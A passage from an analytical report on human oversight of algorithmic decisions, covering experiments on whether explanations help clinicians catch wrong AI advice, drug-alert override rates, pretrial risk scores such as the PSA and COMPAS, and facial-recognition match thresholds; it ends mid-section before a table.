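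Utah's medical licensing board learned of the agreement only after the state had made it. In April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. The state replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The pilot continued, and the two sides have since formed a working group.

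The limits may also loosen. Doctronic left injectable drugs off the list for safety but hopes to add some later, and one of its founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy researcher quoted in TechTarget, warns that companies may change such tools significantly after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that Utah announced three more pilots in October 2026. One covers renewals, and another lets an AI system prescribe certain acne drugs to patients who have never taken them. At first, clinicians will review the decisions before they take effect, as they do for Doctronic.

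## Do explanations help clinicians catch wrong advice?

The prescription pilot in Utah and Google's history-taking system both rely on clinicians to stop bad outputs. With the weakest model, the five-gate checker would have sent nearly half of its cases to clinicians. Their review protects patients only if they notice when the system is wrong. Designers often add explanations to help them notice. Researchers can test whether this works by giving clinicians advice that the researchers know is wrong.

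### Heat maps that exposed a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a large randomized test in JAMA in 2023, with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, each participant read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Two cases came without AI advice to measure baseline accuracy, six came with an AI model's ratings, and one came with the opinion of a hypothetical colleague.

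Some ratings came from a reasonably accurate model, and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to rate pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the ratings and 226 to also see a heat map, a post-hoc explanation that marks the parts of the X-ray the model relied on. With the biased models, the heat maps highlighted features irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as low bone density. Baseline accuracy was 73%, and the advice changed it as follows.

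| Source of the advice | Change without heat maps | Change with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased advice lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by eleven points. Heat maps reduced that loss by only about two points, which was not a significant improvement. Without heat maps, most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that the patients did not have.

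The heat maps correctly showed that the model was relying on the wrong part of the image, and the researchers had expected clinicians to notice. Jabbour says in Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Clinicians can't recognise a faulty heat map for pneumonia if they don't know what a sound one looks like.

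The figures also give a rough idea of how much biased advice a hospital could tolerate. If a share p of the advice comes from a biased model and the rest from the accurate one, the average change in accuracy without heat maps is

2.9 · (1 − p) − 11.3 · p

This reaches zero when p is about 20%, or about 33% with heat maps. The gap between these thresholds depends on small differences that may be due to chance.

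The participants, who answered a web survey, were younger than the average clinician and did not specialize in reading images. Specialists don't seem to gain much from such explanations either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. An AI prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding an image explanation raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

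Experience offers some protection against wrong advice, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

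### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can give its reasons in sentences, which a clinician should find easier to check than a coloured X-ray. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. They randomly assigned each radiologist to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The last column shows how often radiologists gave the model's diagnosis when both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong.

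| Output from GPT-4 | Change in accuracy compared with no AI | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | +5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short justification | +2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The last column supports this only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list of five. Radiologists who read faulty reasoning followed it about as often as radiologists who saw a wrong diagnosis with almost no reasoning, so the gain in accuracy must have come largely from other sources. The model was right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (16 cases out of 20, compared with 15), and radiologists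 were at least as willing to accept its correct diagnoses. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that accounted for whether the advice was correct, but the advantage was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases in which all three outputs were equally right or wrong.

Some agreement with wrong advice is also coincidence, because difficult cases mislead both people and models. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured this by generating the AI's suggestions in every consultation but showing them in only some. When the main suggestion was wrong, physicians gave a matching diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations where they saw it and 38.8% where they did not. With only 13 physicians, the difference was not statistically significant. The paper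 lists the assistant's maker, Medsys AI, among its affiliations.

Citations are the form of explanation closest to a written rule, because a reader can check the passage they point to. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology first answered questions alone. They then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

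In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they saw no support for the model's answer in the citations, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one citation supported it. Trusting such citations was reasonable on average, because the model was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found support, compared with 65.8% of the others.

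These counts are small, and the citations weren't randomly assigned. Physicians already persuaded by the wrong answer may have been more inclined to see support for it, so the experiment can't show that the citations caused physicians to change their minds.

Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint on a 2025 trial, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation of AI output. They all diagnosed six invented cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. After statistical adjustment, that group's diagnostic reasoning score was 14.0 points lower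 than the other half's. If the whole loss fell on the three cases with errors, it averaged about 28 points in each.

A follow-up preprint, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, reports a countermeasure that worked. All 72 physicians, who were also trained in AI, received recommendations with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light shows physicians which recommendations to doubt without explaining the recommendations, much as a checker flags outputs for review. The trial can't separate the traffic light's effect from that of the benchmark figure. Half of the recommendations also contained errors,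 so a warning was often worth heeding. In a hospital where one recommendation in a hundred is wrong, most warnings could be false alarms.

Some evidence favours explanations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, cites a study in which clinicians who saw explanations did better on a measure that combined accepting correct advice with rejecting incorrect advice. Such a measure can improve even if clinicians only get better at accepting correct advice, as may have happened with Spitzer's radiologists. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a 2025 review, found that the most consistent influences were whether the advice was correct and what clinicians already thought of AI, rather than whether the system gave explanations.

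Most of these experiments used invented or selected cases with no patient at risk. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a field trial of a chatbot that prepares patients for a specialist visit. Researchers could not distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not. This suggests that the physicians were not simply copying the chatbot's assessments, but it does not show that they would have caught a wrong one.

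### Drug alerts that state their reason

Prescribing software used explicit rules long before hospitals used language models. When a doctor orders a drug that could interact with one the patient already takes, an alert names the interaction and its possible consequences, and often recommends a change of dose or extra monitoring. The doctor can therefore see which rule the order triggered while deciding whether to prescribe the drug.

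Clinicians still dismiss most of these alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a 2025 review, cites override rates of 49% to 96% for drug interaction alerts across health systems. The median was 87%, close to the 92.9% that Souza and colleagues found for soft limits on infusion pumps. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* lists low clinical relevance, poor visual design and inconsistent drug databases among the causes.

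As with the pumps, the override rate does not show how many overrides were mistakes. The closest evidence in the 2025 review comes from a large academic hospital whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission. A later examination classified 92% of them as clinically insignificant, so a clinician who judged every alert correctly would have overridden 92% of them. An alert can also be accurate but unhelpful. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* found that most alerts in one system had appropriate content, but many were not relevant to the particular patient.

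### One flag in eleven

An invented example shows why even a good checker produces so many needless alerts. Suppose doctors place 1,000 drug orders, of which 10 are dangerous. The checker flags 9 of the 10 dangerous orders and 90 of the 990 safe ones. It catches 90% of the dangerous orders and correctly passes about 91% of the safe ones, yet only 9 of its 99 flags, or one in eleven, are for dangerous orders. Safe orders are so much more common that even a small error rate on them produces most of the flags.

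Now compare two groups of doctors who both override 90 of the 99 flags.

| How they choose which flags to override | Override rate | Dangerous orders stopped |
|---|---|---|
| They read each alert and judge it correctly | 91% | 9 |
| They dismiss alerts by habit, without regard to content | 91% | 0.8 on average |

The two groups have the same override rate, but one stops eleven times as many dangerous orders as the other. Counting how often people overrule a system, including how often judges depart from a risk score, therefore doesn't show whether they overrule it in the right cases. With alert fatigue, doctors drift from the first row towards the second as they learn that the next alert is probably false.

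Flags become worth reading again when fewer of them are false. The academic hospital replaced its system with a more selective one, which produced 75% fewer alerts. The same cut in the invented example would leave about 25 flags. If all nine real flags were kept, more than one in three of the remaining flags would be real. If the cut removed three of the real flags, doctors would have to catch those three dangerous orders without help.

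*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, published in 2026, uses one hospital's records to show which alerts contribute least, by counting how often the system intercepted a prescription at each of three alert levels.

| Level of alert | Alerts | Prescriptions intercepted | Interception rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 3,321 | 96.9% |
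| Warning | 68,341 | 37,039 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 517 | 1.0% |

Reminders made up 42% of all alerts but just over 1% of interceptions, so the hospital could have removed them and lost little, unless the 517 errors they intercepted included serious ones. Mandatory alerts are close to a hard constraint, and they succeed more because they are enforced than because they explain the problem better. However, the hospital had moved lower-risk categories down to reminders, so the alert levels cover different problems and comparing their rates doesn't isolate the effect of enforcement.

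More knowledge about the patient also helps. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break down these drugs. Clinicians overrode only 37% of the 2,361 alerts. The rate was 60% for patients who had been prescribed such a painkiller before and 4% for everyone else. Clinicians may have reasoned that a drug the patient had already taken without trouble was safe to repeat, although the override figures don't show whether they were right. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* similarly uses recorded tolerance of a drug to identify false allergy alerts.

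### Rule traces after the event

Even if a busy doctor gets little from a rule trace, other people can use it later. Auditors can reconstruct a decision, patients can ask why a system refused them a drug, and engineers can find a badly written rule, which is the use best supported by evidence.

*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined six months of alert logs from the Mayo Clinic's hospitals, excluding drug-interaction and drug-allergy alerts. Of about 1,500 different alerts that interrupted staff, 11 produced nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode the most frequent alert 99% of the time. It asked physicians to verify the medicines a patient took at home, and it fired whenever a physician opened that part of the record before the pharmacist had finished with it. An alert about suicidal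 thoughts fired because of old diagnoses, such as depression, instead of the reason for the current admission. The combined logs clearly showed these patterns, which no single nurse or doctor could have seen.

The logs showed where faults occurred, but not always why. In April 2023, overrides of an alert about infection precautions rose sharply, but technical staff found no error in the rule. Interviews showed that the hospitals had just ended universal masking, so the rule no longer matched how people worked.

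Post-hoc explanations can help engineers in the same way. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. Inspecting the model showed that it treated a priest's visit as a strong sign that a patient would soon die. The prediction may have been accurate in that hospital's records, but it would fail wherever visiting habits differed. Developers searching for such faults have more time to ask why an input matters than Jabbour's clinicians, who had a patient to diagnose.

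The best example in these fields of a benefit to auditors is the school-bus incident in Austin, where investigators used the record of one question and one answer to locate the error. The benefit to patients is still hypothetical. A patient who knew that a rule had blocked a drug because of a recorded allergy could point out that the allergy record was wrong, but neither the Mayo study nor the work on intensive care tested whether patients can obtain or use a record of why a drug was blocked.

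## Pretrial risk scores and the rules attached to them

The prediction tools that researchers have studied most closely in court are statistical models and point scores, not neural networks like those police use to match faces. They matter here because courts and legislatures have attached written rules to them, and researchers have measured how judges then acted. Researchers can also use them to test whether a short, readable rule can replace an opaque model. According to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), most American courts now use such tools when deciding whether to release defendants before trial.

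### Nine factors and a matrix

Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home while the case is pending. The law presumes the defendant innocent, so the judge must weigh the harm of detention against the risk that the person will miss court or commit a crime. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) estimates these risks from nine factors covering age, the current charge and criminal history. Its developers started with 960 possible factors and the records of 746,525 released defendants, according to *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment*. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, which paid for the work, states in *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) that the tool does not use race, ethnicity or geography.

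The points are public. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, list them as follows.

| Factor | Missing court | New crime | New violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current charge is violent | – | – | 2 (3 if aged 20 or younger) |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior conviction | 1 | 1 (2 if both a misdemeanour and a felony) | 1 |
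| Prior violent convictions | – | 1 (2 if three or more) | 1 (2 if three or more) |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |
| Missed court in the past two years | 2 (4 if more than once) | 1 (2 if more than once) | – |
| Missed court longer ago | 1 | – | – |
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |

Software converts each of the first two totals to a score from 1 to 6. A total of 4 or more in the last column raises a "violence flag".

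Each county writes a matrix that matches scores to release conditions. The points behind the scores come from statistics, but the county decides how much risk to accept. In a simplified version of the matrix from Dane County, Wisconsin, defendants with both scores below 5 should get a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court with no deposit, and everyone else should pay cash bail. The county also recommended cash bail for anyone with a violence flag, certain serious violent charges or an extradition, whatever their other scores.

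Suppose police arrest a 21-year-old man for shoplifting. He has another charge pending and one misdemeanour conviction, and he missed a court date last year. For the risk of missing court, he gets 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points, which convert to a score of 4. For the risk of a new crime, he gets 3 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 7 points, which convert to a score of 5. He gets only 2 points for the risk of violence, too few for a flag. Because one score has reached 5, the matrix recommends cash bail.

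Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), which maintains the tool, requires every report to show the result for each factor as well as the three scores (*PSA Requirements*, 2022). The report is therefore a complete rule trace. If a court dismissed the pending charge last week and nobody updated the database, the defendant's lawyer can point out the error. Without that charge, his new-crime total falls to 4, his score falls to 3, and the matrix recommends a signature bond.

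The lawyer can also object that a 23-year-old with the same record would score 4 and avoid cash bail, an argument that is possible only because the points are public. This objection is to the specification rather than the estimated state, because the man really is 21. The judge may accept either argument or ignore the recommendation, so the matrix is a soft constraint.

### A randomised trial in Dane County

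Researchers from Harvard's Access to Justice Lab and other universities tested the PSA in Dane County between mid-2017 and the end of 2019. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the design. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and staff calculated the scores for all of them. In even-numbered cases, the judge received a printout with the scores, the factors behind them and the recommendation. In odd-numbered cases, the judge decided without the printout, but still had the police officer's account of the arrest and sometimes parts of the criminal history.

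*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared the judge's decisions with the recommendations in 1,891 cases from the first year.

| | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Judge departed from the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Judge gave a signature bond although the matrix recommended cash | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge required cash although the matrix recommended a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
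| Judge required cash, in all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge followed the matrix more closely with the printout but required cash bail just as often. Even when shown the recommendations, the judge rejected almost half of those that called for cash bail.

Whether the decisions improved is harder to measure. A judge can make two kinds of mistake: giving a signature bond to someone who then misses court, and requiring cash from someone who would have come back anyway. The second kind is invisible, because nobody observes what that person would have done on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues get around this with the random assignment. Both groups should contain about the same share of people who would return on a signature bond, so if fewer of them received one in one group, more of them must have had to pay cash. This gives

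change in error rate = change in share (signature bond, missed court) − change in share (signature bond, appeared)

Courts record both shares on the right. With the printout, 221 of 948 defendants received a signature bond and missed court, and 484 received one and appeared. Without it, the figures were 218 and 487 of 943. The first share was therefore 0.2 percentage points higher with the printout and the second was 0.6 points lower, so the error rate was 0.8 points higher. A rough calculation puts the margin of error at about 7 points either way. The data show no sign of improvement, but they are consistent with a modest benefit or harm.

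The same method estimates that following the PSA's recommendations automatically would have produced more errors than the judge made, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who would not have offended. A large language model in the judge's place also did worse than the judge.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) gives the final results for the whole trial, with two years of follow-up. Among defendants with a new-crime score of 5, like the invented shoplifter, 45% received a signature bond when the printout was available and 58% when it was not. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. But 28% of all defendants whose cases had the printout were involved in new criminal activity, compared with 27% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also found no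 significant difference in missed hearings, violent crime, days in jail or racial fairness.

Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations and call both uncertain. The scores may have predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low ones. Or bail itself may make little difference, since they estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If so, even the large shift at score 5 could have changed very little, because moving 13 of every 100 defendants from a signature bond to cash bail would alter the behaviour of only 0.65 of them (5% of 13). Even a perfectly accurate score would then have little effect, because the bail decision it informs hardly affects the outcome.

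The trial may have understated the printout's effect on decisions. A judge who sees the scores in half of the cases can learn which factors add the most points and apply that to the other half, which would make decisions in the two halves more alike. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how a trial's design can change the measured effect of a score on judges. The simulation does not change defendants' behaviour, so it does not test the finding that outcomes stayed the same.

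According to a presentation by the research organisation MDRC (2023), the county gave judicial officers the PSA in every assessed case from January 2020, four years before the final report on the results.

*Bail Reform in North Carolina* (Smith, 2019) reports more encouraging results from Mecklenburg County, which began using the PSA in 2014 as part of wider bail reforms. According to the study, the county released more defendants without a significant rise in missed hearings or new charges. The other reforms make it harder to tell how much the score itself contributed.

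### How Kentucky's judges returned to their habits

In Dane County the recommendation was only advice. A 2011 Kentucky law went further, making risk assessment mandatory in every bail decision and release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, law professor Megan Stevenson used data from more than a million criminal cases to study the law's effects.

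In the first months, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020). By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. Stevenson told the outlet that judges "were going back to their prior ways".

The effect on who left jail was smaller. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* calculates that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the default recommendation, but it rose by only 4, from 63% to 67%. The median judge overruled the recommendation in about two-thirds of these cases. Some of the people judges released without bail would probably have paid bail and gone home under the old system.

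Frequent overrides are not necessarily mistakes, as the drug alerts showed. In Kentucky, missed hearings and pretrial crime rose along with releases, so some overrides may have prevented harm. But the law set a default without holding judges to it, and most of the releases it called for did not happen.

The wording of a recommendation still affects judges' decisions. Albright studied Kentucky between 2011 and 2013, when the recommendations given to judges changed but the predictions behind them did not. Judges' decisions changed in response, so a recommendation has an effect separate from any information about risk.

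Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied risk scores in sentencing. They found that judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but here too judges seemed to use the scores less over time. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

Frequent departures can also become a legal problem. In Harris County, Texas, judges departed from the pretrial department's release recommendations up to 66% of the time, according to *Judging Risk*. A federal court held that the county's cash-bail system violated due process because judges' decisions were arbitrary in practice.

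### Changing the rule without making it worse

If the scores or the matrix are too harsh, a county might want to use its own data to improve them. But a fixed rule produces no evidence about the alternative. Everyone with 4 points for violence gets a flag, so nobody knows what such people would do if the judge saw no flag. Ben-Michael and colleagues developed their 2021 method, safe policy learning, for this situation. It considers every outcome consistent with the data and stated assumptions, and changes the rule only if the change helps even in the worst case.

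In an invented example, everyone with 4 points is flagged and 6% of them commit a violent crime, while no one with 3 points is flagged and 5% do. The analysts assume that one extra point can change the rate among unflagged people by at most 2 percentage points, so between 3% and 7% of the 4-point group would commit a violent crime without a flag. In the worst case, removing the flag from 100 people leads to one additional crime. If each flag does 1 unit of harm to the defendant and the county combined, the change prevents 100 units of harm. It is therefore worth making if a violent crime does less than 100 units of harm, and otherwise the old rule stays.

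In general, the method chooses the rule π that will

maximise, over all candidate rules π, the lowest value of V(π, m) for any m in M

V is the expected benefit after subtracting costs, m is one possible account of how people behave under each recommendation, and M is the set of accounts that fit the data and the assumptions. Because the old rule is among the candidates and its value is known from experience, the chosen rule's worst case is at least as good as the old rule's actual result.

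Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this to the Dane County data, with an 80% confidence level to allow for chance. When a violent crime was treated as between 1 and 11 times as bad as a flag, the safe choice was to raise the threshold for the flag from 4 points to 6, which would remove 95% of the flags. At 11 times or more, the method kept the old threshold. Many people would consider a violent crime well over 11 times as bad as a flag, and for them the analysis supports no change.

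The researchers then assigned a penalty to a judge's decision to require cash bail instead of to the flag, since the judge makes the final decision. They found no safe improvement to the flag's points unless they ignored statistical uncertainty. They also left the matrix unchanged, except when they weighted a violent crime about the same as a recommendation for cash bail. The effects were too small and the data too noisy to support other changes, with only 109 violent crimes in 1,891 cases.

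The guarantee is conditional, like those for shields and safety filters. It fails if the true behaviour lies outside M, for instance because one extra point matters more than the analysts assumed. Narrower assumptions make improvements easier to find but the guarantee less trustworthy. At 80% confidence, the designers also accept up to a one-in-five chance that the guarantee fails because of sampling error. The answer also depends on how many flags are considered equivalent to one violent crime, which the method can't settle.

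### COMPAS and the warnings in State v. Loomis

Anyone with the table of points can recalculate a PSA score. COMPAS, a commercial tool from Northpointe, scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, but Northpointe treats the formula as a trade secret. In Wisconsin, prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving in a drive-by shooting, which he denied, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. His presentence report showed high risk on all three COMPAS scales, and the trial judge mentioned the assessment when ruling out probation. Loomis received six years in prison and challenged the use of COMPAS.

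Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of a score whose formula was secret, that a score based on group data denied him an individual sentence, and that the tool improperly took account of his sex. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments but set rules for using the score. A sentencing court may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The court also may not treat it as the deciding factor in whether the person can be supervised safely in the community, and must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

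Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must state these limits, along with five warnings:

- Northpointe has kept secret how the tool weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin. Such tools also need regular monitoring and updating.
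- Its developers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The third warning refers partly to an analysis of about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, which found that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as higher risk far more often than white defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis.

These rules are soft constraints, and compliance is hard to check. The trial judge had called Loomis "high risk" on the basis of COMPAS, but later said the sentence would have been the same without it. The Supreme Court accepted this. A judge who gave the score too much weight could sincerely say the same, since people often can't tell how much a number has influenced them. One concurring justice tried to clarify the rule by writing that courts may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, but no one else can observe this difference in a judge's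 thinking.

The warnings describe the tool's general weaknesses but don't help a judge tell whether a particular score is wrong. Heat maps mostly failed to give clinicians the same kind of help. Loomis could check his 21 listed answers, such as 12 previous arrests, but not how much each one counted, while the shoplifter's lawyer could check both. Another concurring justice wrote that the Supreme Court itself had not understood COMPAS. The judges had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked but received few answers, and they had refused a brief from Northpointe.

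### Three lines instead of a secret formula

If an opaque score predicts no better than a readable one, the secrecy buys nothing. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues tested this in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2018). Their program, CORELS, searches for a short list of if–then rules that minimises

share of wrong predictions + λ · number of rules

Here λ is the price of each extra rule. The program discards whole families of lists once it can prove that none of them beats the best one found so far. At the end it can certify that no other list built from the same conditions scores better. On the Broward County data, it produced a list that predicts a new arrest within two years if the person is

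1. male and aged 18 to 20, or
2. aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
3. anyone with more than three prior offences.

For everybody else it predicts no arrest. The list was about as accurate as COMPAS, and both were right roughly two times in three.

A readable rule can still be unclear. The 21-year-old shoplifter has one conviction and one pending charge. If the pending charge counts as a prior offence, the second line predicts an arrest; if not, the list predicts none. But a lawyer can see the ambiguity and ask for a definition. A lawyer can also challenge the first line, because it predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a woman of the same age and record. In Loomis's case, by contrast, the two sides could not agree on how COMPAS used his sex.

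In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, one of the creators of CORELS, argues that high-stakes decisions, including those made by courts, should not rely on an opaque model where a readable one does as well. She reasons that a post-hoc explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly would be identical to the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. She also argues that readable models are not necessarily less accurate, because when many different models fit the data about equally well, some of them are likely to be simple.

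One reply is that this holds for tables of meaningful facts, such as age and prior convictions, but less clearly for images or sound. For example, nobody has a three-line rule that recognises a school bus in a photograph. Companies also have less reason to develop a tool if competitors can copy its formula, although a public body can pay for the work, as a foundation did with the PSA.

A further objection is that being able to see how a model works may not help people use it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues had volunteers estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how a simple model worked were no better at following it when it was right, and were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to read. Estimating apartment prices is very different from deciding bail,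 but the result agrees with the medical experiments.

The match between CORELS and COMPAS may also be due more to the data than to the models. If age and criminal history contain only a little information about future arrests, a short list of rules can capture nearly all of it, and a complex model can't do better. Both then misclassify one person in three. The Dane County trial is consistent with this, since the PSA is fully readable and using it still did not improve outcomes. The strongest argument for readable scores is that defendants can find and contest errors in them, which is true even if the scores are no more accurate.

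### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives defendants some of these protections directly. It bans tools that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Its high-risk category includes other systems that assess the risk of offending for the police, and systems that help judges interpret facts and apply the law to them. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep automatic logs, document how their systems work and design them so that people can oversee them. Public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system.

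Article 86 also gives people significantly affected by a decision the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A defendant like Loomis could ask how the court used the score in sentencing, whereas Wisconsin's warnings go to the judge, who may or may not act on them. The article does not clearly entitle the defendant to see the formula, so the dispute over trade secrets could return.

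The duties for these high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The right to an explanation is in a different chapter, but it covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk, so it will probably help defendants little before December 2027. The ban on predictions from profiling alone has applied since February 2025.

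A simple point score may fall outside the Act, whose definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Statisticians derived the PSA's points from data, but the finished tool just adds them up, so lawyers could argue for either classification. If such scores are excluded, a European defendant would have a right to an explanation of an opaque model but not of a table of points, which would be far easier to explain.

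## Facial recognition and the rule that a match is only a lead

Police use neural networks rather than point scores to match faces, and the main rule for preventing wrongful arrests applies to the people who use the networks. Under this rule, detectives can investigate a match as a lead, but a match alone is not enough to arrest anyone.

### From a photograph to a list of candidates

The network turns a photograph of a face into a vector, a list of numbers. Training adjusts the network until two photographs of the same person produce similar vectors and photographs of different people produce dissimilar ones. To identify a stranger in security footage, police take the vector of that image, called the probe, and compare it with the vectors of all the faces in a gallery, such as a database of custody photographs. A common measure of the similarity between two vectors u and v is

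s = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

This score equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The software ranks the gallery by this score and returns the closest candidates. For searches after a crime, London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) uses a system that flags a potential match only if the result exceeds a set threshold, according to the Alan Turing Institute's *Evaluating the use of facial recognition in UK policing* (2023).

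The similarity threshold is a hard constraint because the software applies it to every comparison, and a face that scores below it never reaches a detective. But it sets a minimum for how closely two faces resemble each other, not for the probability that they belong to the same person. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* reports a former Nevada casino security officer's testimony that he received up to a dozen false alerts a day with similarity scores of 100%. His declaration supports a lawsuit by Jason Killinger, whom police arrested after the casino's system mistook him for a man the casino had banned.

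The lead-only rule is a soft constraint because the arrest happens outside the software. Even a program that prompted the detective for other evidence could not verify that the evidence pointed to the suspect.

### Why most candidates can be innocent

The expected number of innocent candidates in a search is the number of people in the gallery multiplied by the probability that the system wrongly matches two different people at a given threshold. At one false match per 100,000 comparisons, a gallery of 10 million yields about 100 innocent candidates. If the culprit is in the gallery and the search finds him, he is one of about 101 candidates. If he is not in the gallery, every candidate is innocent, including the one ranked first.

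A stricter threshold removes innocent candidates, but it also removes culprits whose images are poor. The table gives invented figures for 1,000 searches of this gallery, where the culprit is in the gallery for half of the searches.

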